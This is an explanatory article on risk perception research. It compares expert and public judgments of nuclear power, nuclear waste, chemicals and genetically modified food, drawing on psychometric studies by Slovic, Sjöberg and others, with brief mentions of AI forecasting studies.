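# Expert and public judgments of technological risk: nuclear power, chemicals, biotechnology and AI

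## How do researchers measure perceived risk?

Risk perception research is the branch of psychology that studies how people judge the dangers of activities and technologies. Its basic measure is perceived risk, which is how risky a person judges something to be, usually given as a rating on a scale. The field developed in the United States in the 1970s, when public opposition to nuclear power and other technologies puzzled industrialists and regulators. Paul Slovic, one of its founders, argued in *Perception of risk* (1987) that people who promote and regulate health and safety need to know how others think about risk, because well-meant policies may otherwise fail.

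Much of this research measures the expert–lay gap, the difference between the risk judgments of experts and those of the general public on the same question. Experts have usually given lower risk ratings than the public for nuclear power, chemicals and biotechnology, but survey results for AI are less consistent. The meaning of a gap depends a good deal on what researchers asked for, such as a rating of riskiness, an estimate of deaths or the probability of some event.

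### Starr's question

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr asked "How safe is safe enough?" and looked for the answer in the risks people already accepted. He assumed that society had reached a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of each activity by trial and error. If so, accident statistics and economic data reveal the trade-offs people accept, and researchers don't need to run a survey. This approach is called revealed preferences.

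*The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, recounts two conclusions that Starr drew from data on several common industries and activities. The first is that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could carry about eight times the risk. The second is that, for the same benefit, people accept risks from voluntary activities such as skiing about 1,000 times as great as those they tolerate from involuntary hazards such as food preservatives.

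Starr's method depends heavily on the assumption of an optimum. People may live with a hazard because they have never heard of it or because they cannot avoid it, and the accident statistics look the same either way. Doubts about Starr's assumptions led Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues to ask people directly, in a 1978 study of "expressed preferences". The participants were Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands.

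The answers fit poorly with the idea of an optimum. About half of the judgments were that a hazard should be safer, 40% that its risk was acceptable, and 10% that it could be riskier. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. This time 26% of judgments were "should be safer" and 66% were "acceptable". Some of the shift may come from differences between the two samples, though many of the hazards had also become less deadly in the meantime.

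The evidence for Starr's other claims is mixed. In 1978 people did tolerate somewhat more risk from activities they thought beneficial (correlations of 0.42 and 0.31 in two groups), but Fox-Glassman and Weber found no such relationship. Starr also probably attributed too much of the factor of 1,000 to voluntariness, which is hard to separate from other characteristics. Skiing, for example, is voluntary, but it is also familiar, and skiers have some control over what happens to them. In the 2013 study, hazards that seemed more voluntary also tended to seem more controllable (a correlation of 0.80).

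### A psychometric study, step by step

The 1978 study became the model for the psychometric paradigm, in which researchers ask people to rate many hazards on many characteristics, then look for the factors behind the ratings. Fox-Glassman and Weber copied the original instructions closely, so their paper can serve as a guide to the method.

Researchers begin with a list of hazards. The 1978 list has a deliberate mix of 30 activities and technologies, from nuclear power, pesticides, handguns and surgery to bicycles, skiing and home appliances.

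Participants next rate the risk of dying from each item, considering everyone it affects and ignoring its benefits. They put the 30 items in order, give the least risky a 10, and rate the rest in proportion, so a 20 means twice as risky. There is no upper limit. The instructions call this "a difficult, if not impossible, task" and compare it to voting on legislation about nuclear power or highway safety, where people never have all the facts either. In 2013 the average ratings ranged from 17 for food colouring to 77 for handguns, with bicycles at 20 and nuclear power at 64. A separate group rated benefits in the same way, and both groups judged how much safer each item would have to be, or how much riskier it could be, for its risk to be acceptable.

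Then participants rate every hazard on nine seven-point scales. The table gives the scales, with the average ratings that Fox-Glassman and Weber obtained for nuclear power and bicycles.

| Characteristic | 1 means | 7 means | Nuclear power | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | voluntary | involuntary | 5.08 | 1.82 |
| Timing of harm | immediate | delayed | 4.39 | 3.14 |
| Knowledge among those exposed | known precisely | not known | 3.59 | 2.22 |
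| Knowledge in science | known precisely | not known | 2.47 | 2.29 |
| Control | uncontrollable | controllable | 2.19 | 5.42 |
| Newness | new | old | 3.73 | 6.42 |
| Deaths at once | one at a time | large numbers | 5.97 | 2.33 |
| Dread | calm | gut-level dread | 5.28 | 1.61 |
| Severity of a mishap | certain not to be fatal | certain to be fatal | 5.71 | 3.42 |

Many of the nine scales are correlated. Hazards that people think are unknown to science also tend to seem unknown to those exposed, and hazards that people dread tend to be the ones they expect to kill. Factor analysis is a statistical method that uses these correlations to find a small number of underlying dimensions, or factors, that reproduce most of the variation in the original scales. Each scale has a "loading" on each factor, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely the two are correlated. In the 2013 data, two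 factors captured 84% of the variance, and a third would have added only 6%.

Researchers name each factor according to the characteristics that load on it. Dread risk combines lack of control, dread, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and unfair distribution of harm. Unknown risk covers harms that are unobservable, new, delayed and poorly understood. Unfair distribution and unobservability come from later studies with longer lists of characteristics. In 1978, the dread scale loaded slightly more on the "unknown" factor than on the "dread" factor, and control also loaded mostly on "unknown". By 2013, both clearly belonged to dread risk. Studies repeatedly find two factors of broadly this kind, but which scales belong to which factor is less settled than the names imply.

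The last step is to score each hazard on both factors and plot it. The best-known of these maps, in Slovic's 1987 article, places 81 hazards according to ratings on 18 characteristics. Nuclear reactor accidents and DNA technology, as genetic engineering was then called, are in the quadrant where dread risk and unknown risk are both high. Bicycles, power mowers and cars are in the opposite quadrant because people dreaded them little and knew how they caused harm. The other two quadrants include nerve gas, which people dreaded but thought they understood, and microwave ovens, which seemed poorly understood but not very frightening.

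### What the map predicts

For lay people, a hazard's position on the map predicts fairly well how risky they think it is and how strictly they want governments to regulate it. Dread risk matters most, as Slovic and colleagues found. In the 2013 data, among hazards with the same level of dread, people gave higher risk ratings to those they believed they understood better, such as smoking, handguns and police work. "People fear the unknown" is therefore a poor summary of the ratings, at least for these 30 hazards. Nuclear power was an outlier on both factors in 1978, but by 2013 it ranked only tenth of 30 on unknown risk while remaining high on dread.

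The influence of unknown risk is clearer in how people react to accidents. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania killed nobody immediately, yet it led to stricter regulation and large costs for the whole nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues suspected that people had taken it as a warning about what else might happen. For each of 30 hazards, they asked 78 students to imagine an accident that killed one or two people and rate how strongly it would signal worse to come. These ratings correlated at 0.58 with dread risk, 0.71 with unknown risk and 0.92 with the two combined. People learn little about buses in general when one skids on ice, but they may take a small reactor accident as a sign that the engineers do not have the technology under control.

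These findings are based on averages, and a pattern across hazards need not hold across people. Slovic and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 95 lay participants to check, for each hazard, whether those who dreaded it more also rated it riskier. The correlation reached 0.20 for only 13 of the 30 hazards. This weak result is partly an artefact of agreement, because if nearly everyone dreads nuclear power, dread cannot explain why some people rate it riskier than others do. Gardner and colleagues (1982) sought a wider range of opinion on nuclear power by surveying 367 people, including Sierra Club environmentalists, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers, and found many of the familiar relationships. Still, the map is better evidence about why perceived risk differs between hazards than about why people disagree over the same hazard.

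Another objection is that researchers choose the characteristics in advance. When Johnson and Tversky instead asked people how similar various hazards were, they got a different arrangement. Homicide, for instance, was close to war and terrorism, although its ratings on the standard characteristics look quite different from theirs. Slovic and colleagues accepted the point and wrote that there is "no universal cognitive map". Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky (1982) objected more fundamentally that a method focused on individual minds misses the social processes that determine which dangers a society worries about.

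### Ratings, deaths and probabilities

Ratings of riskiness have no unit. Nuclear power's rating of 64 in 2013 means, roughly, that people judged it six times as risky as the hazard they each ranked lowest. The highest average rating was 250 in 1978 and 77 in 2013, but the order of the hazards was much the same (a rank correlation of 0.83). It is therefore reasonable to compare the order of hazards across two studies, but close to meaningless to compare the level of their ratings.

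Researchers can ask people how many deaths a hazard causes and, for familiar hazards, check the answers against statistics. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes experiments in which students and League of Women Voters members estimated annual US deaths from 41 causes. People mostly knew which causes were common and which were rare, but they overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, but stroke killed about 11 times as many.

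The estimates also depended on how researchers asked the question. Participants who first learned that 50,000 Americans a year died in motor vehicle accidents gave higher figures for most other causes than participants who first learned of 1,000 electrocutions, sometimes five times as high. The difference was larger when researchers changed the format of a question about influenza. When they asked for the number of deaths per 100,000 cases, the average answer was 393. When they said that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and asked how many die, the average answer was 4,800, or 6 per 100,000.

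The probability of an event needs a stated event and a stated period, and the period can change the impression completely. A disabling injury occurs about once in every 100,000 car trips per person, which sounds negligible. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chance of at least one such injury is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{40{,}000} \approx 0.33.$$

In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime figure looked more favourably on seat belts than people who considered a single trip.

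Two people can agree on the number of deaths and the probability of accidents and still give very different risk ratings. Suppose both believe that bicycles kill 1,000 people a year in their country, and that nuclear power kills nobody in a normal year but has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 20,000, which averages out at 20 deaths a year. One of them uses "risk" to mean average deaths, so she gives nuclear power a 10 and bicycles a 500. The other cares far more about the possible catastrophe than the average, and minds that the victims would have had no say in it, so he gives bicycles a 10 and nuclear power a 200. She rates nuclear power one-fiftieth as risky as bicycles and he rates it 20 times as risky, a difference of a factor of 1,000.

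In the study *Rating the Risks*, experts and three lay groups ranked the same 30 hazards. The experts' ratings followed annual deaths so closely that they apparently took "risk" to mean "deaths per year". The lay groups' ratings followed annual deaths only moderately. Yet when lay people are asked to estimate annual deaths, their figures are somewhat like the technical estimates, so ignorance of the death toll cannot fully explain the difference.

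For nuclear power, the lay participants had disasters in mind. When researchers asked how many people would die if the coming year were disastrous, almost 40% of respondents gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths. The Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government assessment, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and put the odds against it at about 2,000,000 to 1 in any year, with 100 reactors running. Part of this gap is a real disagreement about how bad an accident could get. But respondents were asked to assume a disastrous year, not to judge how likely one was, so they could accept the study's odds and still answer 10,000.

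### Who the experts and the public are

An expert is someone whose training or work gives them specialist knowledge of the hazard, and the lay public is everyone else. The early studies sampled only a narrow part of the lay public. *Rating the Risks* drew on college students, members of the League of Women Voters, and members of the Active Club, a business and professional group. These groups disagreed with one another about nuclear power.

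"Expert" can also mean two kinds of specialist. Technology specialists, such as engineers who design reactors or computer scientists who train AI models, know how a technology works or is built. Risk specialists study the harms a technology may cause, as toxicologists do for chemicals. Some people are both, but there is no reason to expect the two groups to agree, and if a survey mixes them, the average may describe neither group.

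Studies of AI often also include superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within months or a few years. Superforecasters usually lack specialist knowledge of the technology, but they are not typical members of the public either, so a difference between them and AI specialists is not an expert–lay gap. Participants in forecasting studies estimate the probability that a stated event will happen by a stated date, whereas most of the classic findings on nuclear power and chemicals are based on ratings.

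## How far apart are experts and the public on nuclear power?

The best-known measurement of the gap between experts and the public comes from *Rating the Risks*, in which Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared how the two groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. The experts ranked it 20th, just below railways and just above food colouring.

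### The 30-hazard study

The lay participants were 40 League members, 30 college students and 25 Active Club members. The researchers chose the 15 experts from across the United States for their professional involvement in risk assessment. Among them were a geographer, an environmental policy analyst, an economist, a lawyer, a biologist, a biochemist and a government regulator of hazardous materials. Most were therefore closer to risk specialists than to technology specialists, and the listed fields do not include nuclear engineering. Fifteen people from such different fields provide weak evidence about experts in general, and Rowe and Wright criticise the methods of the early expert–lay studies in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*.

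The researchers averaged the risk ratings within each group and ranked the items by their averages. The table shows the ranks of ten of the 30 items, with 1 as the riskiest.

| Activity or technology | Experts | League | Students | Active Club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 20 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Motor vehicles | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Handguns | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Smoking | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Police work | 17 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
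| Surgery | 5 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Mountain climbing | 29 | 15 | 22 | 12 |
| Non-nuclear electric power | 9 | 18 | 19 | 19 |
| Swimming | 10 | 19 | 30 | 17 |
| X-rays | 7 | 22 | 17 | 24 |

The League and the experts ranked nuclear power 19 places apart, the largest gap for any item. But the gap depends on which lay group is compared with the experts, since the Active Club's ranking was only 12 places from theirs. All the groups roughly agreed on many other hazards. Across all 30 items, the rank correlation between the League and the experts was about 0.59.

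The experts also ranked some technologies as riskier than the League did. They ranked X-rays 7th, while the League ranked them 22nd, and for non-nuclear electric power the ranks were 9th and 18th. In the full list, the experts placed 17 items higher than the League did and 13 lower. Similarly, Slovic (2012) reports in *The perception gap* that most radiation experts see less risk than the public does in nuclear power and nuclear waste, but more in medical X-rays and in radon, a natural radioactive gas.

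The ranks in the table can't show whether experts see less risk overall. Any ranking of 30 items has an average rank of 15.5, whichever group made it. If the experts rank nuclear power lower than the public does, they must rank something else higher.

The underlying ratings don't show which group sees more danger in total either, because each participant gave a 10 to the item they thought least risky and rated the others in proportion to it. If an expert believed every hazard on the list was a tenth as dangerous as a League member believed it to be, the two could still give identical ratings. The study is good evidence that the two groups disagreed about how risky nuclear power is relative to other hazards, but comparing the total danger they see requires a scale with a fixed meaning, such as deaths or years.

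### Two definitions of risk

Slovic and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to people meaning different things by "risk", since the experts' ratings followed annual deaths much more closely than lay ratings did. They had technical estimates of those deaths for 25 of the 30 hazards. Some estimates, such as those for handguns and commercial aviation, came from counts of known victims, while those for nuclear and fossil-fuel power plants depended on uncertain inference.

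League members and students, both lay groups, ranked nuclear power first for risk even though they gave it the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year of any hazard. It stood out from the other hazards because of the deaths they expected in a bad year. More than a quarter of respondents gave answers that implied at least 100,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous.

The experts and the three other groups gave similar average answers on the psychometric questionnaire's nine characteristics, and nuclear power was at or near the undesirable end of every scale. For the League and the students, the researchers could predict risk ratings almost perfectly from dread, the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal, and people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. The experts' risk ratings were not related to any of the nine characteristics. It looks as though the experts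 knew that nuclear power was involuntary, dreaded and potentially catastrophic, but did not count those features as part of its risk.

The agreement on dread calls for some caution, though, because respondents use the dread scale to rate how people in general feel about a hazard. An expert could therefore give nuclear power a high score without dreading it.

The experts' apparent definition, expected deaths, is a standard one in risk analysis. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, an essay by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, quotes a nuclear example from 1985, in which the worst meltdown that analysts normally considered would kill 50,000 people and had a probability of 1 in 100 million per reactor-year:

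$$50{,}000 \times 10^{-8} = 0.0005 \text{ expected deaths per reactor-year.}$$

That was only about 2% of the average health effects of reactor accidents. By this definition the catastrophe hardly matters.

Experts and the public defined risk differently, but many people also rejected the experts' probabilities. Slovic and colleagues reported that opponents of nuclear power expected a serious accident within their lifetimes, with hundreds of thousands or millions of deaths. If someone expects an accident to kill 100,000 people and puts its chance at 50% over 50 years, that works out to 1,000 expected deaths a year, compared with about 2.5 for 100 reactors in the 1985 example. This person could adopt the experts' definition of risk and still think nuclear power far riskier than the experts do.

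Nobody could settle the probabilities by counting accidents either, because the technology was new and the estimated probabilities were tiny. The nuclear critic John Holdren argued in 1976 that reactors are so complex that the chance of a serious error in the safety analysis is much larger than the calculated chance of an accident. For illustration, suppose an analysis puts the annual chance of a major accident at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the real figure is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about 11 in a million, and about 10 of those 11 come from the possible error.

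Slovic and colleagues noted that people often underestimate the risks of diagnostic X-rays, so at least some of the gap between experts and the public on X-rays is probably about facts. They also suspected that people dreaded nuclear power but not X-rays, which carry similar radiation risks, because people associated nuclear power with nuclear weapons.

Some technical experts concluded that the public needed educating about the "real" risks. I think the evidence supports this more for X-rays than for nuclear power. Statistics on deaths from nuclear power wouldn't change what people mean by risk or show how likely a meltdown is.

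### Sjöberg's challenge

Lennart Sjöberg, a psychologist at the Stockholm School of Economics, rejected the view that experts are objective and the public is emotional. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), he argued that researchers kept replicating the standard findings only because they used the same misleading method each time.

One of Sjöberg's complaints is that the psychometric model leaves most of the variance in perceived risk unexplained. This is compatible with the near-perfect predictions in *Rating the Risks* because those were of group averages, which explain little about why individuals disagree over the same hazard. In a dispute over a particular reactor or waste site, the disagreement between neighbours is usually what matters, so his complaint has some merit there.

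He also disputed the importance of the model's main factors. According to *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm*, novelty matters little, researchers have measured dread badly, and trust in the people who manage a risk matters less than trust in science. For example, a person might believe that a waste agency is honest and competent but doubt that anyone knows what will happen to buried waste over thousands of years. An earlier review, *Risk perception* (Sjöberg, 1998), gave a larger role to attitudes and moral values.

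His alternative explains more. In *Public risk perception of nuclear waste*, Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg (2009) accounted for about 65% of the variance in perceived nuclear waste risk with a broad set of attitudes and risk perceptions. Some of this may be because some predictors are close to what they predict. People who dislike nuclear power may rate its waste as dangerous for that reason, or they may dislike it because they think the waste is dangerous, and a regression on survey answers cannot separate these two explanations. Fear of radiation, another notable predictor, is hard to distinguish from dread of a nuclear hazard.

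Sjöberg made the more radical claim that experts' risk perception has the same structure as the public's and usually the same level. The exception was risks they are responsible for managing, which he held they judge to be drastically smaller than the public does. He drew partly on a 1994 study he did with Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg of experts on nuclear waste and ionising radiation. According to CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018), these experts rated every hazard of nuclear technology as low but rated radon as high as the public did. The dimensions behind their ratings resembled those of the public.

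Sjöberg's result conflicts with *Rating the Risks*, where the experts' ratings were unrelated to the qualitative characteristics. The size and make-up of that 15-person panel make it a poor basis for dismissing his result. But the panel also doesn't fit well with his rule about responsibility. Most of its members did not run reactors or manage nuclear waste, so under his rule they should have seen nuclear power much as the public did, but they ranked it 20th. I think that Sjöberg was right to doubt that experts' judgments are free of qualitative considerations, but that responsibility for a hazard can't fully explain the gap.

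### Nuclear waste

Researchers have compared experts and the public more directly on nuclear waste, by asking both groups the same questions. For *Decidedly Different*, Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1993) gave questions from a US national survey to people at a meeting of the American Nuclear Society, a professional association. The questions covered the risks of high-level waste, trust in the managers of the waste programme, the costs and benefits of an underground repository, and the images a repository brought to mind. The two groups differed on most questions, and their images of a repository were vastly different.

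However, many people who attend a nuclear society meeting have built careers in the field, and scientists' judgments of nuclear waste vary with the kind of employer they have. The comparison is therefore between the public and people close to the nuclear industry, and the gap may be wider than the one between the public and scientists in general.

The American public's opposition was clear at the time. Slovic, Flynn and Layman (1991), in *Perceived risk, trust, and the politics of nuclear waste*, reported that more than a dozen surveys in five years had given a uniformly negative picture. One of the largest, in autumn 1989, questioned over 2,500 people by telephone, including a separate sample in Nevada, where the government planned to build the repository. The paper traced the opposition to long-standing images of fear and dread, and to distrust after the mishandling of waste at military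 weapons plants.

*Physical and Managed Risk of Nuclear Waste* (Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg, 1997), a Swedish study, asked for answers in fixed units, which avoids the problem with ranks and relative ratings. Three samples of the public, one of experts and one of politicians judged how many years nuclear waste could injure people and how many metres down in bedrock it should go. They answered separately for low-level waste such as protective clothing, medium-level waste such as filter material, and high-level waste, which is mostly used fuel.

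| Sample | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public, 1987 | 590 | 48% |
| Public, 1992–93 | 1,179 | 65% |
| Public, 1995 | 541 | 53% |
| Experts, 1992–93 | 138 | 69% |
| Politicians, 1995 | 330 | 63% |

A few respondents gave enormous numbers, so Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg compared geometric means, which extreme answers affect less than they affect ordinary averages. The experts thought that high-level waste would stay dangerous for about 20,000 years. The public's figure was about 2,000. Yet the public wanted a deeper repository than the experts did, and deeper than the roughly 500 metres in the Swedish plans. The difference in depth was much smaller than the difference in years, but both were statistically significant. (The paper is inconsistent about the politicians. It gives their estimate as 500 years, but also says that they gave longer times than the public.)

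The experts accepted a shallower repository even though they expected the material to remain dangerous ten times as long as the public did. Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg interpreted the answers about time as judgments of physical risk, and the answers about depth as judgments of managed risk, the danger that remains after precautions. On this reading, the experts thought the hazard would last longer but were more confident that it could be contained.

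The correlations only weakly support that interpretation. Among politicians and the public, people who saw more risk in nuclear waste wanted it buried slightly deeper (correlations of 0.19 to 0.21), but their estimates of how long it stays dangerous had almost no relationship to perceived risk. Those who trusted the experts wanted a slightly shallower repository, but the strongest correlation was only −0.16, or less than 3% of the variance, so trust is at most a small part of why individuals chose different depths. Some of the difference between experts and the public also has a simpler explanation, since many experts presumably knew the official plan and gave a depth close to it.

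Events in Storuman, a northern Swedish community of about 7,000 people, also suggest that trust is not the main issue. In September 1995, 70.5% of voters there rejected further investigation of a possible repository site. In interviews with Drottz-Sjöberg afterwards, opponents talked about tradition, personal control, future generations and preserving wilderness, while supporters talked about investment and jobs. Most of these concerns would remain even if everyone agreed on the expected number of deaths.

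### Has the gap narrowed?

American opinion now looks fairly favourable to nuclear power. Deep Isolation's *YouGov US Survey Report* (2026) found that 61% of respondents supported its continued use. Similar shares thought it was important for energy security and could provide affordable, stable electricity prices. But worries about accidents, radiation releases and the lack of a permanent disposal site for the waste remained widespread, and 81% wanted a permanent solution for high-level waste to be a national priority. YouGov surveyed 1,000 US adults, a sample Deep Isolation describes as nationally representative. Deep Isolation commissioned the poll and develops waste-disposal technology, so it has a commercial interest in the finding about waste, though less obviously in the overall level of support.

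Opinion seems to have been more evenly divided after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. The Department of Energy's *Public Preferences Related to Consent Based Siting* (2013) reported that Americans saw the risks and benefits of nuclear energy as nearly balanced and disagreed about building new reactors. However, someone may support the continued use of existing plants without wanting new ones, so the two surveys cannot give a reliable figure for how much opinion has changed.

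Support is also a poor measure of perceived risk. People can come to support nuclear power because electricity is expensive or imported fuel seems insecure, even if they think it is as dangerous as before. The 2013 repeat of the original psychometric study measured perceived risk more directly. Its participants gave nuclear power a lower average risk rating than handguns, whereas League members in the 1970s had ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk. But the repeat used a small online sample and had no expert panel.

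Even a clear fall in public concern would not show that the gap had narrowed, because experts may have changed their minds too. The 2026 poll did not survey experts, so it cannot show whether the two groups are closer than they were in the 1970s. It does suggest that a majority can support nuclear power even while the worries about accidents and waste found in the early studies persist.

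## Does the same gap appear for chemicals and biotechnology?

Toxicologists see much less risk in chemicals than the public does, and gene-technology experts see much less in genetically modified (GM) food. The surveys behind these findings included more experts than the 15-person panel that ranked nuclear power, and they covered specific beliefs as well as overall ratings. That makes it easier to tell when a disagreement comes from a factual mistake. Disagreements about chemicals often do, but opposition to GM food has more to do with whether people think it is useful.

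### Dose and response

In toxicology, the dose is the amount of a substance that a person takes in, and the response is its effect on the body. The basic principle is that "the dose makes the poison", which means that any substance, including salt and water, can do harm at a high enough dose.

For a carcinogen, a substance that can cause cancer, the response is usually a probability. Suppose that a lifetime dose of 100 units of some chemical gives cancer to one person in 100. The simplest assumption is that the risk falls in proportion to the dose, so the risk from 0.001 units is

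$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{0.001}{100} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}.$$

The chemical might instead have a threshold, a dose below which it has no effect. If the threshold were 1 unit, the risk from 0.001 units would be zero. Toxicologists often disagree about whether a threshold exists, because effects this rare are nearly impossible to observe. With or without a threshold, a person who takes in 0.001 units will almost certainly not get cancer from it.

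Small doses aren't always harmless, however. The epidemiologist Lanphear (2017) was taught as a student that toxic chemicals such as lead had a safe threshold. He now writes that very low concentrations of lead, pesticides and flame retardants can be hazardous, especially during early brain development, and that in many cases there is no apparent safe level.

### The American survey

In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) asked experts and lay people the same questions to find out whether the public thinks about chemicals in terms of dose. The respondents were 170 members of the Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. They later gave parts of the questionnaire to about 300 more Portland residents and to two national samples, of 600 and more than 3,000 people, to check that the first results were reliable.

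The main figures come from a shortened version of the paper, also called *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil (formerly Kraus), Malmfors and Slovic. The public paid much less attention to dose than the toxicologists did and tended to see chemicals as either safe or dangerous. Fewer than half of the Portland respondents, and fewer than a quarter of the national sample, recognised that exposure to a carcinogen does not make a person likely to get cancer. About 40% of the public said they did everything they could to avoid contact with chemicals in their daily lives.

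The same people understood that dose matters for prescription drugs, which they viewed fairly favourably even though drugs can be quite harmful, but they did not apply this idea to chemicals in general. Neil and colleagues suggested that people think of carcinogens as they think of contagion, where a brief contact may be enough to make someone ill. MacGregor, Slovic and Malmfors (1999) followed this up in *How Exposed Is Exposed Enough?* with a series of studies of what lay people mean by "exposure", because earlier research had suggested that lay people and toxicologists use different models to judge it.

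The survey also asked about a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000,000 from exposure to a chemical, and 30% of the public did not agree that this was too small to worry about. If everyone in a population of 330 million faced that risk, the expected number of cases would be

$$330{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} = 33$$

over a whole lifetime, or about one case every two and a half years in the entire country.

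Some of the 30% probably didn't grasp how small the number is. Others may have doubted that anyone could estimate a risk so precisely, or objected to a company exposing them to any risk without asking. Many experts share the last objection. In a later survey of Canadian toxicologists, only a third agreed that society may impose a very small risk on people without their consent, and 55% disagreed.

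### The Canadian replication

That survey was part of *Intuitive Toxicology II*, a replication published in 1995. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues wrote to all 490 members of the Canadian Society of Toxicology in 1993, and 150 replied. The researchers compared these answers with those from 1992 telephone interviews with 1,506 Canadian adults. Both groups rated health hazards as posing almost no, slight, moderate or high risk.

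The public was more likely than the toxicologists to choose "high risk" for 36 of 38 hazards. *Rating the Risks* reported ranks, which could not have shown this difference. Such a lopsided result is hard to explain by wording or a skewed sample alone, although the two Canadian groups may have understood "high" somewhat differently and fewer than a third of the toxicologists replied.

The toxicologists largely agreed that a chemical's risk depends on the dose. More than 80% rejected the statement that a person exposed to a carcinogen will probably get cancer some day, and 94% rejected the idea that chemicals are either safe or dangerous with nothing in between. Only 9% of toxicologists agreed that natural chemicals are less harmful than man-made ones, compared with 56% of the public. The toxicologists have the stronger case here, since many plants produce poisons.

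Yet about 30% of the Canadian toxicologists said they tried hard to avoid contact with chemicals in their daily lives, which surprised the researchers. In a British survey, 27.5% of toxicologists said they would not drink tap water that contained a carcinogen, even at levels below regulatory concern. The American public's 40% is less surprising given these figures, although the questions differed. Evidently a person can understand how harm depends on dose and still prefer to avoid a small exposure when avoiding it is easy.

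*Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) reports a survey of the British Toxicology Society that received 312 replies, a response rate of 36%. Three-quarters of these toxicologists believed that carcinogens that do not damage DNA have a threshold dose, below which they do not cause cancer. Only a third believed this of carcinogens that do damage DNA. Some toxicologists would therefore agree with a lay person who says that certain carcinogens have no completely safe dose, but it would be a mistake to conclude that any dose is likely to cause cancer.

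### Disagreement over animal tests

Scientists cannot give people suspected carcinogens, so much of the evidence about chemicals comes from animals. In a standard two-year study, the US National Toxicology Program tests a chemical separately on male rats, female rats, male mice and female mice. Toxicologists then have to extrapolate from rodents to humans, and usually from high doses to much lower ones.

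Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic found that toxicologists were about as divided as the public over whether animal tests predict harm to humans. They had expected toxicologists to trust the tests more than the public did, since toxicology depends on them. The later surveys found similar doubts. The table shows how many people agreed with two statements.

| Statement | Canadian public | Canadian toxicologists | British toxicologists |
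|---|---|---|---|
| An animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's | 60% | 66% | about half |
| If a study shows that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will in humans | 82% | 51% | 35% |

The Canadian groups gave similar answers about animal tests in general but were 31 percentage points apart once a test had found cancer. The public trusted a positive result more than it trusted the method behind it, and the toxicologists trusted it less. (Toxicologists who worked for industry were especially sceptical of positive results.)

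The British survey suggests why toxicologists hesitate. Of the toxicologists, 86% agreed that animal studies overestimate human risk because some cancers occur only at high doses, for instance when the chemical is killing cells, and 78% agreed that they do so because people's exposures are much smaller than the animals'. So although experts and the public both have doubts about animal tests, the experts' doubts mostly lead them to see less risk.

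Toxicologists also disagree about what a particular test shows. The Canadian survey included the results of the four rodent studies of bromoethane, an industrial chemical, under the name "Chemical B". Respondents used the official definitions to judge how strong the evidence of cancer was in each study. They agreed with the official panel most often for female mice, where 56% chose the same category. Only eight respondents matched the panel on all four studies. When asked whether the chemical causes cancer in humans, 59% called it a probable or possible carcinogen and 29% said the data were inadequate.

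Another question described a rubber preservative that contaminates the teats of baby bottles. Most of the toxicologists rated its toxicity as low to moderate, and most rated the risk of using it the same way. But only 25% found its presence in bottle teats acceptable, while 49% did not and the rest had no opinion. Like the public with nuclear power, these experts considered something besides the size of the risk, presumably that babies would be exposed.

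Kraus and colleagues concluded that limitations of the science and disagreements among experts may contribute to controversies over chemicals as much as public misconceptions do. A survey cannot really measure how much each contributes. Only 43% of the Canadian toxicologists agreed that experts can accurately estimate the health risks from chemicals in the environment, so the public's doubts do not seem irrational.

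### Genetically modified food

Molecular biologists raised an early alarm about recombinant DNA, the basis of genetic engineering, but experts in later surveys have seen less risk in the technology than the public has. Savadori, Savio and colleagues (2004), in *Expert and Public Perception of Risk from Biotechnology*, asked experts and non-experts about food and medical applications. The public rated every application as riskier than the experts did, and both groups rated the food applications as riskier than the medical ones. The experts also saw more benefit in both kinds of application than the public did. A weakness of the study is that the non-expert group was, according to Sjöberg, a convenience sample of only 58 people.

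*Public and Scientists' Views on Science and Society*, a 2015 Pew Research Center report, compared the views of US adults with those of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Among the scientists, 88% said GM foods were "generally safe" to eat, compared with 37% of the public. This much-quoted gap of 51 percentage points was the largest on any question in the comparison. However, AAAS members work in every branch of science, and most have no special knowledge of GM food. Part of the gap may come from scientists' greater trust in other scientists' conclusions.

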